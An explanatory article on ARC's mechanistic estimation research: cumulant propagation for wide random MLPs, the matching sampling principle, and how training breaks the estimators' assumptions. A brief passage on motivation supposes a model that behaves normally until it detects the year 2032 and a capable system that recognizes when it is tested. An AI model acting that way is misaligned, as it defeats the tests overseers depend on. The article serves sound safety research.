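# Whether Heuristic Estimates That Work on Random Neural Networks Carry Over to Trained Ones

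## Estimating what a network does on average, and the result for random networks

A neural network is a long calculation controlled by adjustable numbers called weights. To find out how a network behaves on average, engineers almost always run it on many example inputs and average the outputs. Because the weights determine everything the network computes, one can in principle try to calculate the average from the weights alone, without running the network. Researchers call the result a heuristic estimate or, in more recent texts, a mechanistic estimate. It is deduced from the weights, so it does not rely on the assumption that untried inputs will give results like those of the tried ones.

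Most of the work on these estimates comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety. In 2026 ARC's researchers showed that mechanistic estimates can beat running the network, often by a wide margin, when the network is wide and its weights are independent random numbers. Weights are random in this way before training, when the network does nothing useful. Training then changes them step by step to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network performs its task. The mathematics behind the 2026 result requires independent random weights, which trained networks no longer have. Whether the estimates carry over to trained networks is an open question.

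### The network and the average

The networks in question are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), one of the simplest kinds. An MLP takes a list of n numbers, multiplies it by an n × n table of weights, and applies a nonlinear function to each of the n results. That makes one hidden layer, and its output is the input to the next. Each of the n positions in a layer is a neuron. The weighted sum that a neuron receives is its pre-activation, and the value after the nonlinear function is its activation. The number n is the width of the network and the number of hidden layers, L, is its depth. The usual nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. One last table of weights follows the final hidden layer, with no nonlinearity after it. With four hidden layers, and φ standing for ReLU, the whole network is

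M(x) = W₅ φ(W₄ φ(W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x))))

At width 256 this network has 327,680 weights, which is tiny by current standards.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The factor of 2 compensates for the signal that ReLU removes, so typical values stay about the same size from layer to layer. Each input consists of n independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Given the weights of one such network, the task is to estimate the average of each output over all such inputs.

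Most theory of wide networks deals with a different average, taken over random choices of the weights with the input held fixed. In statistical physics, this is an annealed average, while an average for one fixed network is a quenched average. For these MLPs, the annealed average is exactly zero for every input, because each last-layer weight is as likely to be positive as negative. A particular network's average over inputs is not zero, because ReLU activations are never negative. Each neuron therefore has a positive mean, and the last layer adds up those means using that network's own weights. With one wide hidden layer, the total has a typical size of about 0.8, and its sign depends on the weights and varies between outputs. Results about the whole population of random networks, such as the theorem that infinitely wide ones behave like Gaussian processes, help with intuition but do not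 give a particular network's average.

### Sampling and its error

The standard way to estimate a network's average output is Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing N random inputs, running the network on each, and averaging the outputs. The mean squared error, which is the squared gap between the estimate and the true average, averaged over the random choice of inputs, equals the variance of the output divided by N. Both the method and this formula apply whatever the weights are, so they hold for trained networks as well as random ones.

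Its weakness is that the error falls slowly, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many runs. In the networks that Wu and colleagues study, outputs have a variance of around 1, so a mean squared error of ε² takes about 1/ε² runs. Each run takes on the order of n² operations per layer. For a fixed depth, the total time therefore grows as n²/ε², which a mechanistic estimate has to beat.

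### Cumulants and how to propagate them

Wu and colleagues use a compact description of how each layer's activations are distributed, instead of sampling inputs. The description consists of cumulants, a family of summary statistics. First-order cumulants are the neurons' means. Second-order cumulants are their covariances, which measure how each pair of neurons varies together, and a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. Third-order cumulants measure three-way dependence that the means and covariances don't capture, and higher-order cumulants continue this pattern.

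Cumulants, written κ, are defined by expanding the average of a product, written E, into a sum over every way of grouping its factors. Each term is the product of the cumulants of its groups. For two neurons X and Y, E[XY] = κ[X]κ[Y] + κ[X,Y]. For three, E[XYZ] = κ[X]κ[Y]κ[Z] + κ[X]κ[Y,Z] + κ[Y]κ[X,Z] + κ[Z]κ[X,Y] + κ[X,Y,Z], where the last term is the new quantity. Every cumulant of third or higher order is zero for a Gaussian distribution, so a layer's higher cumulants measure how far its activations are from Gaussian.

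There are too many cumulants to keep them all. A layer of width 256 has 256 means, 65,536 second-order cumulants, about 17 million third-order cumulants and more than 4 billion fourth-order cumulants, although many are duplicates because the order of the neurons does not matter. The algorithm therefore keeps only the cumulants up to some maximum order K.

Cumulant propagation starts from the input distribution, whose cumulants are all known exactly. Each mean is 0, each variance is 1, and all other cumulants are 0.

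The next linear layer multiplies the activations by a weight matrix W. If the activations have mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, the pre-activations have mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ. Higher cumulants transform in the same way, with k copies of W for the cumulant of order k. These formulas are exact, so this step introduces no new error.

The algorithm has to approximate at the nonlinearity, because the mean of ReLU(z) depends on the whole distribution of z, which a finite list of cumulants does not determine. In the K = 2 version, called covariance propagation, the algorithm treats the pre-activations as jointly Gaussian with the means and covariances it has just computed. Each neuron's new mean and variance then follow from one-dimensional integrals with known formulas. The new covariance of two different neurons is, to a good approximation, their old covariance multiplied by both neurons'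 probabilities of having a positive pre-activation.

In the first hidden layer of a random network of width 256, for example, each pre-activation has mean 0 and variance close to 2, and the covariance between two of them is typically about 0.125 in size. After ReLU, each neuron has mean 0.56 and variance 0.68. Each is active half the time, so a covariance of 0.125 becomes 0.125 × ½ × ½, or about 0.031. The exact formula has further terms in higher powers of the old covariance, which the estimate omits. The largest of them is about 0.0006. Covariances between different neurons shrink like 1/√n as the network gets wider, so the omitted terms matter less. The Gaussian assumption is also more accurate in wide random networks, because each pre-activation is a sum of many small contributions, none of which dominates, and such sums are close to Gaussian.

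The same shortcut is badly wrong for a neuron paired with itself, because a variance does not shrink with width. Keeping only the first term of the series would give 0.5 instead of the correct 0.68, in a network of any size. Wu and colleagues therefore handle repeated neurons separately. When K is odd, they also keep one extra number from the next order up. With K = 1, the algorithm tracks the means and a single figure for the average variance. When the researchers removed these two adjustments, the error stopped falling with width and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

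With K = 3 or 4, the algorithm also carries three-way and four-way dependence forward. It expands the nonlinearity in Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials suited to Gaussian variables, and uses the coefficients to compute the new cumulants from products of the old ones. This computation is an infinite sum, which the algorithm truncates. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* calls this general design a deduction–projection estimator, which performs one step of the computation exactly, simplifies the result to keep the description from getting too large, and repeats.

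Parts of this method are old. Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton published formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU neuron with Gaussian input in 1999. Several groups have since worked out how to propagate covariances, and ARC introduced cumulant propagation in 2022. The 2026 paper extends the method to any order for wide random networks, analyzes its error, and compares it directly with sampling.

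### What Wu and colleagues proved and measured

In their main theorem, Wu and colleagues proved that for networks of fixed depth, as the width n grows, their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε². Sampling takes n²/ε², which is longer by a factor of n, so for any given depth the algorithm is faster than sampling beyond some width.

Keeping cumulants up to order K reduces the mean squared error to order 1/nᴷ, so each additional order reduces it by another factor of n. The basic algorithm's running time is proportional to nᴷ⁺¹, which guarantees only that it matches sampling over the full range of error targets. The speedup over sampling comes from storing the largest cumulant tables in a compressed, factorized form, which cuts the running time by a factor of n without changing the answer.

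The theorem has several conditions. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues believe that more effort would extend it. The factor of n applies only when ε² is at most of order 1/n², which at width 256 is roughly the accuracy that sampling reaches with 65,000 runs. For less accurate estimates, the theorem guarantees only that the algorithm matches sampling. The depth has to stay constant, because the constants hidden in "of order" get worse as layers are added. Finally, the mean squared error is now an average over the random weights. The algorithm draws no random inputs, so it always returns the same estimate for a given network, and that estimate may be poor for some unusual sets of weights as long as such sets are rare enough. This condition matters most for trained networks, since an optimizer does not pick weights at random.

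A theorem about growing width gives no figure for any specific width, so the researchers also ran the algorithms. They used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers, with five random draws of the weights for each setting. They treated the average over 2³⁴ samples, about 17 billion, as the true value, and measured computation in floating-point operations.

At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With 4 hidden layers, the factor was between about 10 and 100. With 8 hidden layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling at K = 4, the highest order tried. Sampling that spreads its inputs evenly, instead of drawing them independently, improved on plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. These comparisons count operations. In elapsed time, the new algorithms are often slower than sampling because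 nobody has yet optimized the code for real hardware.

Even on random networks, the estimates get less accurate with depth, because each layer's approximation feeds into the next. Sampling does not have this problem. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the network's depth, n its width, and K the order of the approximation. The conjecture also explains why a higher order can make the estimate worse in a network that is deep and not very wide, because the error then grows with a higher power of depth.

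Outside evidence comes from a public contest that ARC ran with the platform AIcrowd in 2026, in which entrants estimated the average activations of random networks within a fixed compute budget. In Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the organizers wrote of their own methods that "they break down as the depth grows." The first phase was a hard test of those methods, with networks 256 wide and 32 layers deep. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of entrants' write-ups made with help from a language model, reports that one team measured how the error grew with depth and found exponents of 2.69 for K = 3 and 4.13 for K = 4, not far from the conjectured 3 and 4. It also reports that the team's improved cumulant method cut the error of the K = 3 algorithm by 77%, but that its mean squared error was still about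 eight times that of sampling with a carefully arranged set of inputs.

The comparison is a little unfair to the cumulant method, which used well under 1% of the computation allowed. But this low use was also a weakness, because the budget was large enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network, and each additional run makes a sampled estimate somewhat more accurate. Going from K = 3 to K = 4 roughly halved the cumulant method's error and took around a hundred billion operations. Cumulants were still of some use at this depth. Another entry from the same team ran a cumulant-style calculation through the first nine layers and used it to correct a sampled average, which lowered the final error by 17.6%. For the second phase, the organizers chose a shape better suited to cumulants, 1,024 wide and 16 deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.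 This lowers the ratio L/n from 1/8 to 1/64.

Wu and colleagues tested their method on rare events by replacing the last ReLU in a network with a threshold that outputs 1 when the pre-activation exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output the probability of crossing the threshold. Sampling with N runs is nearly useless for events much rarer than 1 in N, because the runs usually don't include one. Using compute comparable to 5,695 samples, the K = 3 algorithm had a relative error below 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695. It outperformed every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

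### Why ARC wants such estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) took up the problem because of rare events. An AI system might behave well in every test and still do something disastrous in circumstances that the tests never produced. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* gives the example of a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Running more tests may not help, either because the circumstances are too rare or because a capable system recognizes when it is being tested. ARC's *Competing with sampling* shows how knowing the structure of the problem could help, using the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so estimating it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability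 separately and multiply them, using around 3 million samples in all. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer describes the intended use as estimating the probability of catastrophic failure from what the model has learned, then training the model to lower that estimate, without waiting for a failure to appear in a sample. This is a long way off. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who returned to run ARC that year, puts the chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

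None of this works unless the estimates hold for trained networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectures that some mechanistic estimate always does at least as well as sampling if it receives suitable information about the network. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that a stronger conjecture, that one can always do strictly better, is very likely false. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares extending the estimates to trained networks to a proof by induction, which establishes a claim for a first case and then shows that each case leads to the next. Random networks are the base case, since they are the simplest networks and every training run starts from one. ARC counts the 2026 result for wide random networks as only part of that base case, because the problem remains unsolved for random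 networks that are narrow or whose depth grows with their width. Training is the inductive step. An algorithm would have to start with an estimate that is accurate at one point in training and keep it accurate by updating it after each small change to the weights, accounting for any structure the change added. ARC has ideas for such an algorithm and expects finding it to be much harder than the base case was.

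## What it would mean for a result to carry over to trained networks

ARC's comparison with a proof by induction doesn't specify what must carry over from random networks to trained ones. Saying that a result "carries over" could mean that the same algorithm still gives good estimates, or only that some good estimate exists. The phrase could refer to at least four claims. They need different evidence, and some can be true while others are false.

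### Four claims about transfer

The most direct claim is that the algorithm stays accurate without any change. A researcher could test this by training some networks, running cumulant propagation on their weights, and comparing its mean squared error with that of sampling given the same amount of compute. Lower error for cumulant propagation across many tasks, widths and lengths of training would support the claim, while lower error for sampling on even one common kind of trained network would show that the claim isn't true in general. ARC does not expect the claim to hold because, as its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains, some of the higher-order cumulants that the algorithm drops can matter much more in a trained network.

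An experiment by Wu and colleagues provides a little indirect evidence. They trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher network of width 16, applying gradient descent to a cumulant-based estimate of the loss instead of a sampled one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with similar computation per step. They suggest this may be because there are no good guarantees for partly trained networks. But the method is also weak on random networks this narrow, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of training from that of narrowness.

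A more modest claim is that the algorithm stays accurate once it receives advice, which is extra information about structure in the weights. A small logic circuit in ARC's *Competing with sampling* shows how advice can help. The circuit outputs 1 only if two conditions hold: x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Each input is 1 half the time. An estimate that treats the conditions as independent gives ¼ × ¼ = 1/16, but the true average is 1/8 because both conditions involve x₂. Advice that identifies the shared input corrects the estimate. For trained networks, ARC imagines advice that identifies which higher-order cumulants are worth tracking. Confirming the claim would require a procedure that produces advice for new trained networks with a reasonable amount of computation and lets the estimator match sampling on them. A failure would be evidence only against the form of advice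 tried.

Mathematical tools can also carry over when an algorithm does not. ARC's example is a network with one very wide hidden layer. Its first-layer weights are random, and gradient descent trains only the second layer. ARC expects cumulant propagation to fail here because it drops the high-order cumulants, which are the largest for some choices of second-layer weights. The researchers proposed a different algorithm built from similar parts, which expresses the final pre-activation in Hermite polynomials of the inputs and computes its cumulants from the coefficients. In 2025 they reported substantial progress on this algorithm but no full solution. A working estimator would confirm the claim that tools carry over for the networks it covers. It is hard to imagine what would refute the claim, because it does not specify which tools must carry over or how much they must contribute.

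The broadest claim is ARC's conjecture that some mechanistic estimate can always match sampling, which isn't tied to any particular algorithm. Wu and colleagues give the example of two chess-playing networks. If the conjecture is right, it should be possible to estimate how often one beats the other without playing any games, by reasoning from the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of their strategies.

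Success on many families of trained networks would support this conjecture without proving it. Refuting it would require showing that no mechanistic estimate works, however good the advice, and a defender can always blame a failed estimate on structure that the advice left out. Still, ARC's researchers accept that evidence could count against the conjecture. Winer writes that they do not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers it very likely that good explanations exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than finding the behavior they explain.

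### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls its conjecture the matching sampling principle. *Competing with sampling* explains the intuition with a logic circuit that has 100 input bits. Its average output is about 0.49, but a simple estimate gives 0.5. Sampling detects the difference with about 10,000 runs, whereas a mechanistic estimator has to find its cause. A gap that large would be practically impossible if all 2¹⁰⁰ outputs were independent coin flips, but unremarkable if only the first 10 bits affected the output, since those have just 1,024 combinations. Advice that identifies the 10 bits lets the estimator check every combination and get the exact average with about a tenth as many runs as sampling. If there is time for only 512 checks, the estimator does only somewhat better than sampling, which is why the principle requires only that it match sampling.

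The simplest version covers random instances and uses no advice. It requires an estimator whose squared error, averaged over independent random draws of the weights, is no worse than that of sampling in the same time. Wu and colleagues proved this for wide MLPs of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions. Networks with random weights can still have structure, however. A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly, and ARC expects interesting structure to arise by chance much more often there than in an MLP. In 2025 it listed random recurrent networks as an open problem.

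A worst-case version covers every setting of the weights, including those an adversary picks to mislead the estimator. For each setting, there must be advice that lets the estimator match sampling, and this advice can be at most a constant times as long as the list of weights. ARC justifies this limit by arguing that an object with far more structure than its own size would be an extraordinary coincidence. This version guarantees only that suitable advice exists, which is of little practical use if nobody can find it.

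For that reason ARC also states a version that it calls "train and explain". A training algorithm turns a random seed s, which determines the initial weights and the choice of training data, into trained weights θ(s). An explaining algorithm runs in parallel and turns the same seed into advice π(s). The estimator G receives the weights, the advice, a context c and a tolerance ε. Its task is to estimate μ(s, c), the average output of the network M over random inputs x when the context is c. According to the principle, each architecture has an estimator G such that every training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm, and for every ε > 0:

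Time(explaining) ≤ O(Time(training))

Time(G) ≤ O(Time(M) / ε²)

E[(G(θ(s), π(s), c, ε) − μ(s, c))²] ≤ ε² · E[V(s, c)]

Here Time(M) is the time for one run of the network, V(s, c) is the variance of its output over x, and both E's are averages over random seeds and contexts. The O allows a constant factor. With ε = 0.01, the estimator can take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its mean squared error can be at most 1/10,000 of the average output variance, which is what averaging 10,000 samples would achieve.

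The other two versions are extreme cases of this one. If the training algorithm returns random weights, the explaining algorithm has no time to do anything useful, and the advice can be empty. If both algorithms have unlimited time, the training algorithm can find the worst weights and the explaining algorithm can find the best advice. For real networks, the condition on explaining time is crucial. An explaining algorithm that takes as long as training would double the total computing time, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

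### Advice that contains the answer

The context c is needed because, without it, the advice could be the network's average output, written to enough decimal places, and the estimator could copy it. This would satisfy the time and error conditions without explaining anything.

With a context c, the same advice has to help with many questions. The advice is fixed first, then c is drawn at random, and the estimator must find the network's average output in that context. For a chess-playing network, c might be a position on the board. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible contexts, and a table with an answer for each would be far too long to count as advice. A description of how the network works could be short enough and still apply to all of them. The fix only works if there are many contexts, because a table covering just a few would be short enough to count as advice.

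ARC requires accuracy only on average over contexts, because a context could encode any computer program for the network to run, and advice written beforehand could not explain a program chosen later. A comment on the LessWrong post *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* describes the resulting hope for a structured network with a trillion parameters. One explanation of about the same size should be enough to answer random questions about the network, but a very specific question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice. A question about one particular kind of catastrophe could well be that specific.

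The principle does not require the estimator to check that its advice is true. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The explaining algorithm can record that this happened, but it has no short proof of this from the weights. ARC accepts such unverified advice because the error condition guarantees accuracy on average over training runs. A version with checkable advice would have to allow the estimator more time, by a factor equal to the size of θ, and ARC does not expect that to be practical.

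### What counts as mechanistic

The principle would be trivial if it didn't also require the estimator to be mechanistic, because sampling already meets the time and error conditions. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule, as Winer states it, is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior.

*Competing with sampling* applies the rule to a network with 2ⁿ possible inputs. The only advice suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred trial inputs. A sampling-based estimator would return 1, while a mechanistic one should return 100/2ⁿ, because the trials show the output for only those hundred inputs and give no structural reason to change the estimate of 0 for the rest. Even if the network does output 1 on every input, the mechanistic estimator can return 1 only after it receives advice that explains why.

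This rule allows random numbers. Winer's example is estimating the average, over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, of a function that equals +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the others. Suppose someone evaluates it at 1,000 random points and the values add up to 40. Sampling treats those points as representative of the rest, so it divides 40 by 1,000 and gives 0.04. A mechanistic estimator that starts from an average of zero and treats different values as unrelated still estimates zero for the unchecked points, so it divides 40 by 2³⁰ and gives about 0.00000004.

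Hybrid methods are harder to classify. The contest entry that used cumulants to correct a sampled average drew on the network's structure, but its final answer still relied on untested inputs behaving like the sampled ones, so by ARC's rule it was not mechanistic. ARC's researchers consider their shared sense of "mechanistic" clear enough to guide their work, but it is less helpful to an outsider judging whether a disputed estimator confirms the principle. The summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by their internal workings, but it cannot fully do so while one of its own conditions is informal.

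### From random weights to selected weights

A guarantee on average over random weights gives some protection when someone selects the weights, and an elementary calculation shows how much. Let P(θ) be the probability of the weights θ under independent random draws and Q(θ) their probability after selection. Suppose that selection makes no setting more than R times likelier, so that Q(θ) ≤ R · P(θ) for every θ. Squared errors are never negative, so multiplying both sides by the squared error and adding up over all settings gives

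Σ Q(θ) · error(θ)² ≤ R · Σ P(θ) · error(θ)²

The mean squared error over selected networks is therefore at most R times the mean squared error over random ones. For continuous weights, the same argument works with probability densities.

Suppose an engineer draws 1,000 random networks and keeps the one with the lowest loss. A particular setting of the weights can be kept only if it is among the 1,000 draws, so its probability rises at most 1,000-fold and R = 1,000. This bound holds whatever the engineer selects for, and some forms of selection reach it. If an estimator were exact on 999 of every 1,000 random networks and wrong on the other one, keeping only the networks it got wrong would raise its mean squared error exactly 1,000-fold.

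Selection often increases the error by less than this. If an estimator's errors were Gaussian with mean zero across random networks, choosing the worst of 1,000 networks would raise the squared error only about 12-fold, and the increase would be roughly proportional to the logarithm of R. The extra time ARC would allow for checkable advice follows the same logic, since the size of θ is the logarithm of the number of possible settings.

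Selection can be measured in bits, where b bits correspond to R = 2ᵇ, so choosing from 1,000 candidates is about 10 bits. In random networks with 4 hidden layers and width 256, the best cumulant methods beat sampling by a factor of up to about 100. After 7 bits of selection, the bound allows their error to be 128 times larger, so it no longer guarantees that these methods beat sampling. Selection does not affect the guarantee for sampling. At width 256, each additional order of approximation offsets around 8 bits of selection but takes about 256 times as long.

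Training involves far more selection than this. ARC's analysis suggests that about 40 bits of optimization went into a 10-weight model in *AlgZoo*, its collection of very small trained models. That already allows R to be about a trillion. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the chance that random initialization would produce a network that behaves almost the same as the trained Pythia 31M, a small language model. The estimate is about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or about 1.2 billion bits.

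This figure probably overstates the selection. Scherlis and Belrose's method tends to underestimate how many settings of the weights behave like the trained one, and training might have reached many other networks that perform equally well but behave differently. Even if the number of bits were a thousand times smaller, R could still have 360,000 digits.

The bound is useless at that scale, but the estimates may still be accurate. Training selects for low loss, which may have little to do with the size of the estimation errors. The two are more likely to be connected when the quantity being estimated is the loss itself, because an estimator that misses what a network has learned will tend to predict a loss closer to that of an untrained network. The theorem covers only random networks, so determining the size of this effect requires experiments on trained networks or a theory of the structure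 that training adds.

### Measuring the error on trained networks

A deterministic estimator gives only one number per network, which may be close to the truth by luck. For example, an estimator that returned 95% for every network would have an error of only 0.3 percentage points on a model with an accuracy of 95.3%. Sampling does not have this problem, because researchers can average its squared error over many random draws of inputs to a single network. ARC therefore asks whether a method matches sampling on average over many networks, and describes two ways of obtaining them.

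One option is to repeatedly train the same architecture on the same task with different random seeds. This gives the average over seeds in the "train and explain" condition, and it tests whether a method can handle whatever solution training finds. It takes a lot of compute, because every network needs its own training run and enough samples to establish the true answer. For a 432-weight model that ARC set as a challenge, *AlgZoo* provides five more models with the same architecture from different seeds. If the errors were Gaussian with mean zero, a mean squared error measured on five networks would have a standard error of about 60% of its value.

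The way that needs less compute is to add random noise to the weights of one trained model and average over many noisy copies. The noise must be large enough to change the model's accuracy significantly, or an estimator could do well by always returning the original model's accuracy. This tests whether an estimate follows changes around one learned solution, but not whether the method would work on a network that had learned the task differently. For example, an explanation that a researcher worked out by hand for one model might pass the noise test and be useless for a model trained from a different seed.

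Adding noise to the weights can also make the problem easier or harder. Independent random changes bring the weights closer to the conditions the random-network methods were designed for, so those methods may do better than they would on the original network. The changes can also upset a precise balance between weights that an explanation relies on, making a good explanation look worse than it is.

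In both tests, the accuracy needed to match sampling is easy to calculate. If a model is 95.3% accurate, its correctness on a single input has a variance of 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.045. Estimating its accuracy from 10,000 sampled inputs therefore gives a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimator using the same amount of computation has to be about that accurate across the whole set of networks, and a few large misses can make its average error too high because the errors are squared.

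An average over seeds may not describe the network that developers end up using. If they train 20 networks and keep the best, the chosen network's mean squared error could be up to 20 times the average over seeds, by the same argument as for random weights. The "train and explain" version can account for this by treating all 20 runs and the final choice as a single training algorithm, so that the explaining algorithm can also use information from the rejected runs.

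Estimates are hardest to test for rare events. Researchers can check an estimate by sampling with much more compute than the estimator used, but only if the event is common enough to appear in the samples. For rarer events, they need another way to find the true probability, such as building a network for which it is known.

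## How training breaks the assumptions behind the estimators

Cumulant propagation keeps a few statistics at each layer and drops the rest. This is accurate on wide random networks because the dropped cumulants are small and because the next layer's random weights give them random signs, so they mostly cancel. Training can make some high-order cumulants large. It can also change the next layer's weights so that millions of tiny terms add up instead of cancelling.

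The trouble does not start at the first hidden layer. If the inputs are Gaussian, any weighted sum of them is exactly Gaussian, whatever the weights are. Wu and colleagues point out that their procedures are exact for networks with one hidden layer, and the reason applies equally to trained weights. Errors enter at the second nonlinearity, because its inputs are sums of ReLU outputs, which are not Gaussian. (Inputs that are not Gaussian cause errors of their own.)

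### Why dropping high orders is safe with random weights

The covariance between two neurons in the same layer is roughly a sum of n products, one for each input, of the two neurons' weights on that input. Each product is about 2/n in size. If all n had the same sign, the covariance would be about 2, as large as a variance. With independent weights the signs are random, so the sum is only about √n times as large as one term. The covariance is then about 2/√n, or 0.125 at width 256.

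Three-way dependence is weaker still. The third cumulant of three different neurons includes a sum of n products of three weights. Each product is of size (2/n)^(3/2) and has a random sign, so the sum is of order 1/n. At width 256, the skewness of individual ReLU outputs contributes about 0.01 to the cumulant through this sum.

Wu and colleagues prove a general version for polynomial activation functions. In a random network, the squares of all the cumulants of a given order r ≥ 2 add up to at most a constant times n. There are nʳ of these cumulants, so a typical one has a square of order 1/nʳ⁻¹. The first cumulants dropped by an algorithm that stops at order K are those of order K + 1. Their squares are typically of order 1/nᴷ, which is why the algorithm's mean squared error is also of order 1/nᴷ. The exceptions are cumulants in which every neuron appears an even number of times, such as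 κ[X, X, Y, Y], whose squares are larger by a factor of n. These exist only at even orders, so when K is odd, the algorithm keeps one extra number from order K + 1.

Small errors could still accumulate, because each neuron sums contributions from n others. Suppose that every estimated mean in a layer is off by e. A neuron in the next layer multiplies these errors by weights of size about 1/√n and adds them. If the weights have random signs, the total is about e, so the error grows little. If the signs of the weights matched the signs of the errors, the total would be √n · e. The mean squared error would then be n times larger, which cancels the benefit of an extra order of cumulants.

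The proof rules this out by averaging over one layer's weights at a time. A product of independent Gaussian weights averages to zero unless every weight in it appears an even number of times, so most of the terms vanish. After training, each layer's weights depend on the other layers' weights, so the argument no longer applies.

### How training aligns one layer with the next

A single step of gradient descent is enough to create this dependence. In a network with one hidden layer and one output, gradient descent changes a hidden neuron's incoming weights by an average over the training examples. Each example contributes its input multiplied by the prediction error, the slope of the neuron's nonlinearity and the neuron's output weight. The slope varies from neuron to neuron, but much of its effect is common to all of them. The incoming weights of all the neurons therefore move in nearly the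 same direction, each neuron's by an amount proportional to its output weight.

The step adds a rank-one term s·uvᵀ to the random weights W. The vectors u and v both have length 1: v is the shared direction, and u lists how far each neuron moves along it. The scalar s is the strength of the change. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, proved that the first gradient step is approximately rank-one when the width, the input dimension and the number of training examples are all large and in fixed proportion. Since u is proportional to the output weights, the change is aligned with the next layer from the start.

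Whether this alignment harms the estimate depends on s. Let z = v·x be the component of the input along v, which is standard normal. The rank-one term adds s·uᵢ·z to the pre-activation of neuron i, where uᵢ is typically of size 1/√n. On average, this changes the ReLU output by about half of s·uᵢ·z, plus a term proportional to (s·uᵢ·z)².

Suppose first that s stays fixed as the network gets wider. In a next-layer neuron whose weights follow u, the straight parts add up to about ½·s·z. This total does not shrink with width, but it is Gaussian and covariance propagation accounts for it. The curved parts are of order 1/n each, and their weighted sum is at most of order 1/√n, even if the weights are perfectly aligned. This agrees with a theorem of Ba and colleagues, which shows that with steps of fixed size, a model fitted to the trained features has the same prediction error as if the features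 were Gaussian, and cannot beat the best linear model. The theorem concerns prediction error, not average outputs, but it suggests that mild training may leave the Gaussian approximation usable.

The curved parts stop shrinking once s grows as fast as n^(1/4). Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, proved that above this threshold the hidden layer gains a new component proportional to z². This component affects the next layer's output if that layer's weights correlate with the squares of the entries of u. In simulations with 500 hidden neurons, they compared a target function that had a quadratic part with one where noise of the same variance replaced that part. The errors on the two targets were similar for small steps but differed above the threshold.

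The individual terms can be small in a layer of width 10,000. Suppose s = 20, which is 2n^(1/4), and the rank-one term affects only half of the neurons, adding 0.28z to half of these and subtracting 0.28z from the rest. Each weight of the affected neurons then changes by about a fifth of the typical size of a weight. The squares of all the changes add up to only 2% of the sum of the squares of the original weights.

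A next-layer neuron might have a weight of +0.01 on each affected neuron and −0.01 on each of the others. The linear parts then cancel, but the quadratic parts all have the same sign. Each is about 0.011z², and 5,000 of them with weight 0.01 add up to 0.56z². This term has a standard deviation of 0.80, nearly as large as the 0.83 from the rest of the neuron's input.

The K = 2 algorithm omits this term. The missing covariance correction is only about 0.00025 for each pair of affected neurons, but there are 25 million such pairs, and with these weights their corrections add 0.64 to the variance. The algorithm therefore gives a variance of 0.68 instead of the true 1.32. Third cumulants add up in the same way. The part that does not cancel is about 0.00001 for each triple of affected neurons, but the 125 billion triples together give the next-layer neuron a third cumulant of 1.4. If that neuron's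 weights had random signs, the same triples would typically contribute about 0.000004.

Larger steps change individual neurons as well as their sum. In *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024) model a trained first layer as a random matrix plus a rank-one term whose strength grows like √n. Each neuron's share of z then stays the same size at any width, so even the covariances between neurons no longer shrink. They find that, for predicting the error of a fitted model, the hidden features are equivalent to Gaussian ones once z is held fixed. The approximation therefore fails because of a single number per input, z, which matters for proposals to repair the estimates with advice. Their analysis covers only one training step and relies partly on a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, but it agrees closely with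 simulated networks.

### Neurons that depend on a few large weights

The Gaussian approximation can also fail without any alignment. The central limit theorem makes a pre-activation close to Gaussian only if no single input dominates the sum. If training makes a few weights much larger than the rest, a few terms make up most of the sum, and the pre-activation may not be close to Gaussian even if the neuron has many inputs.

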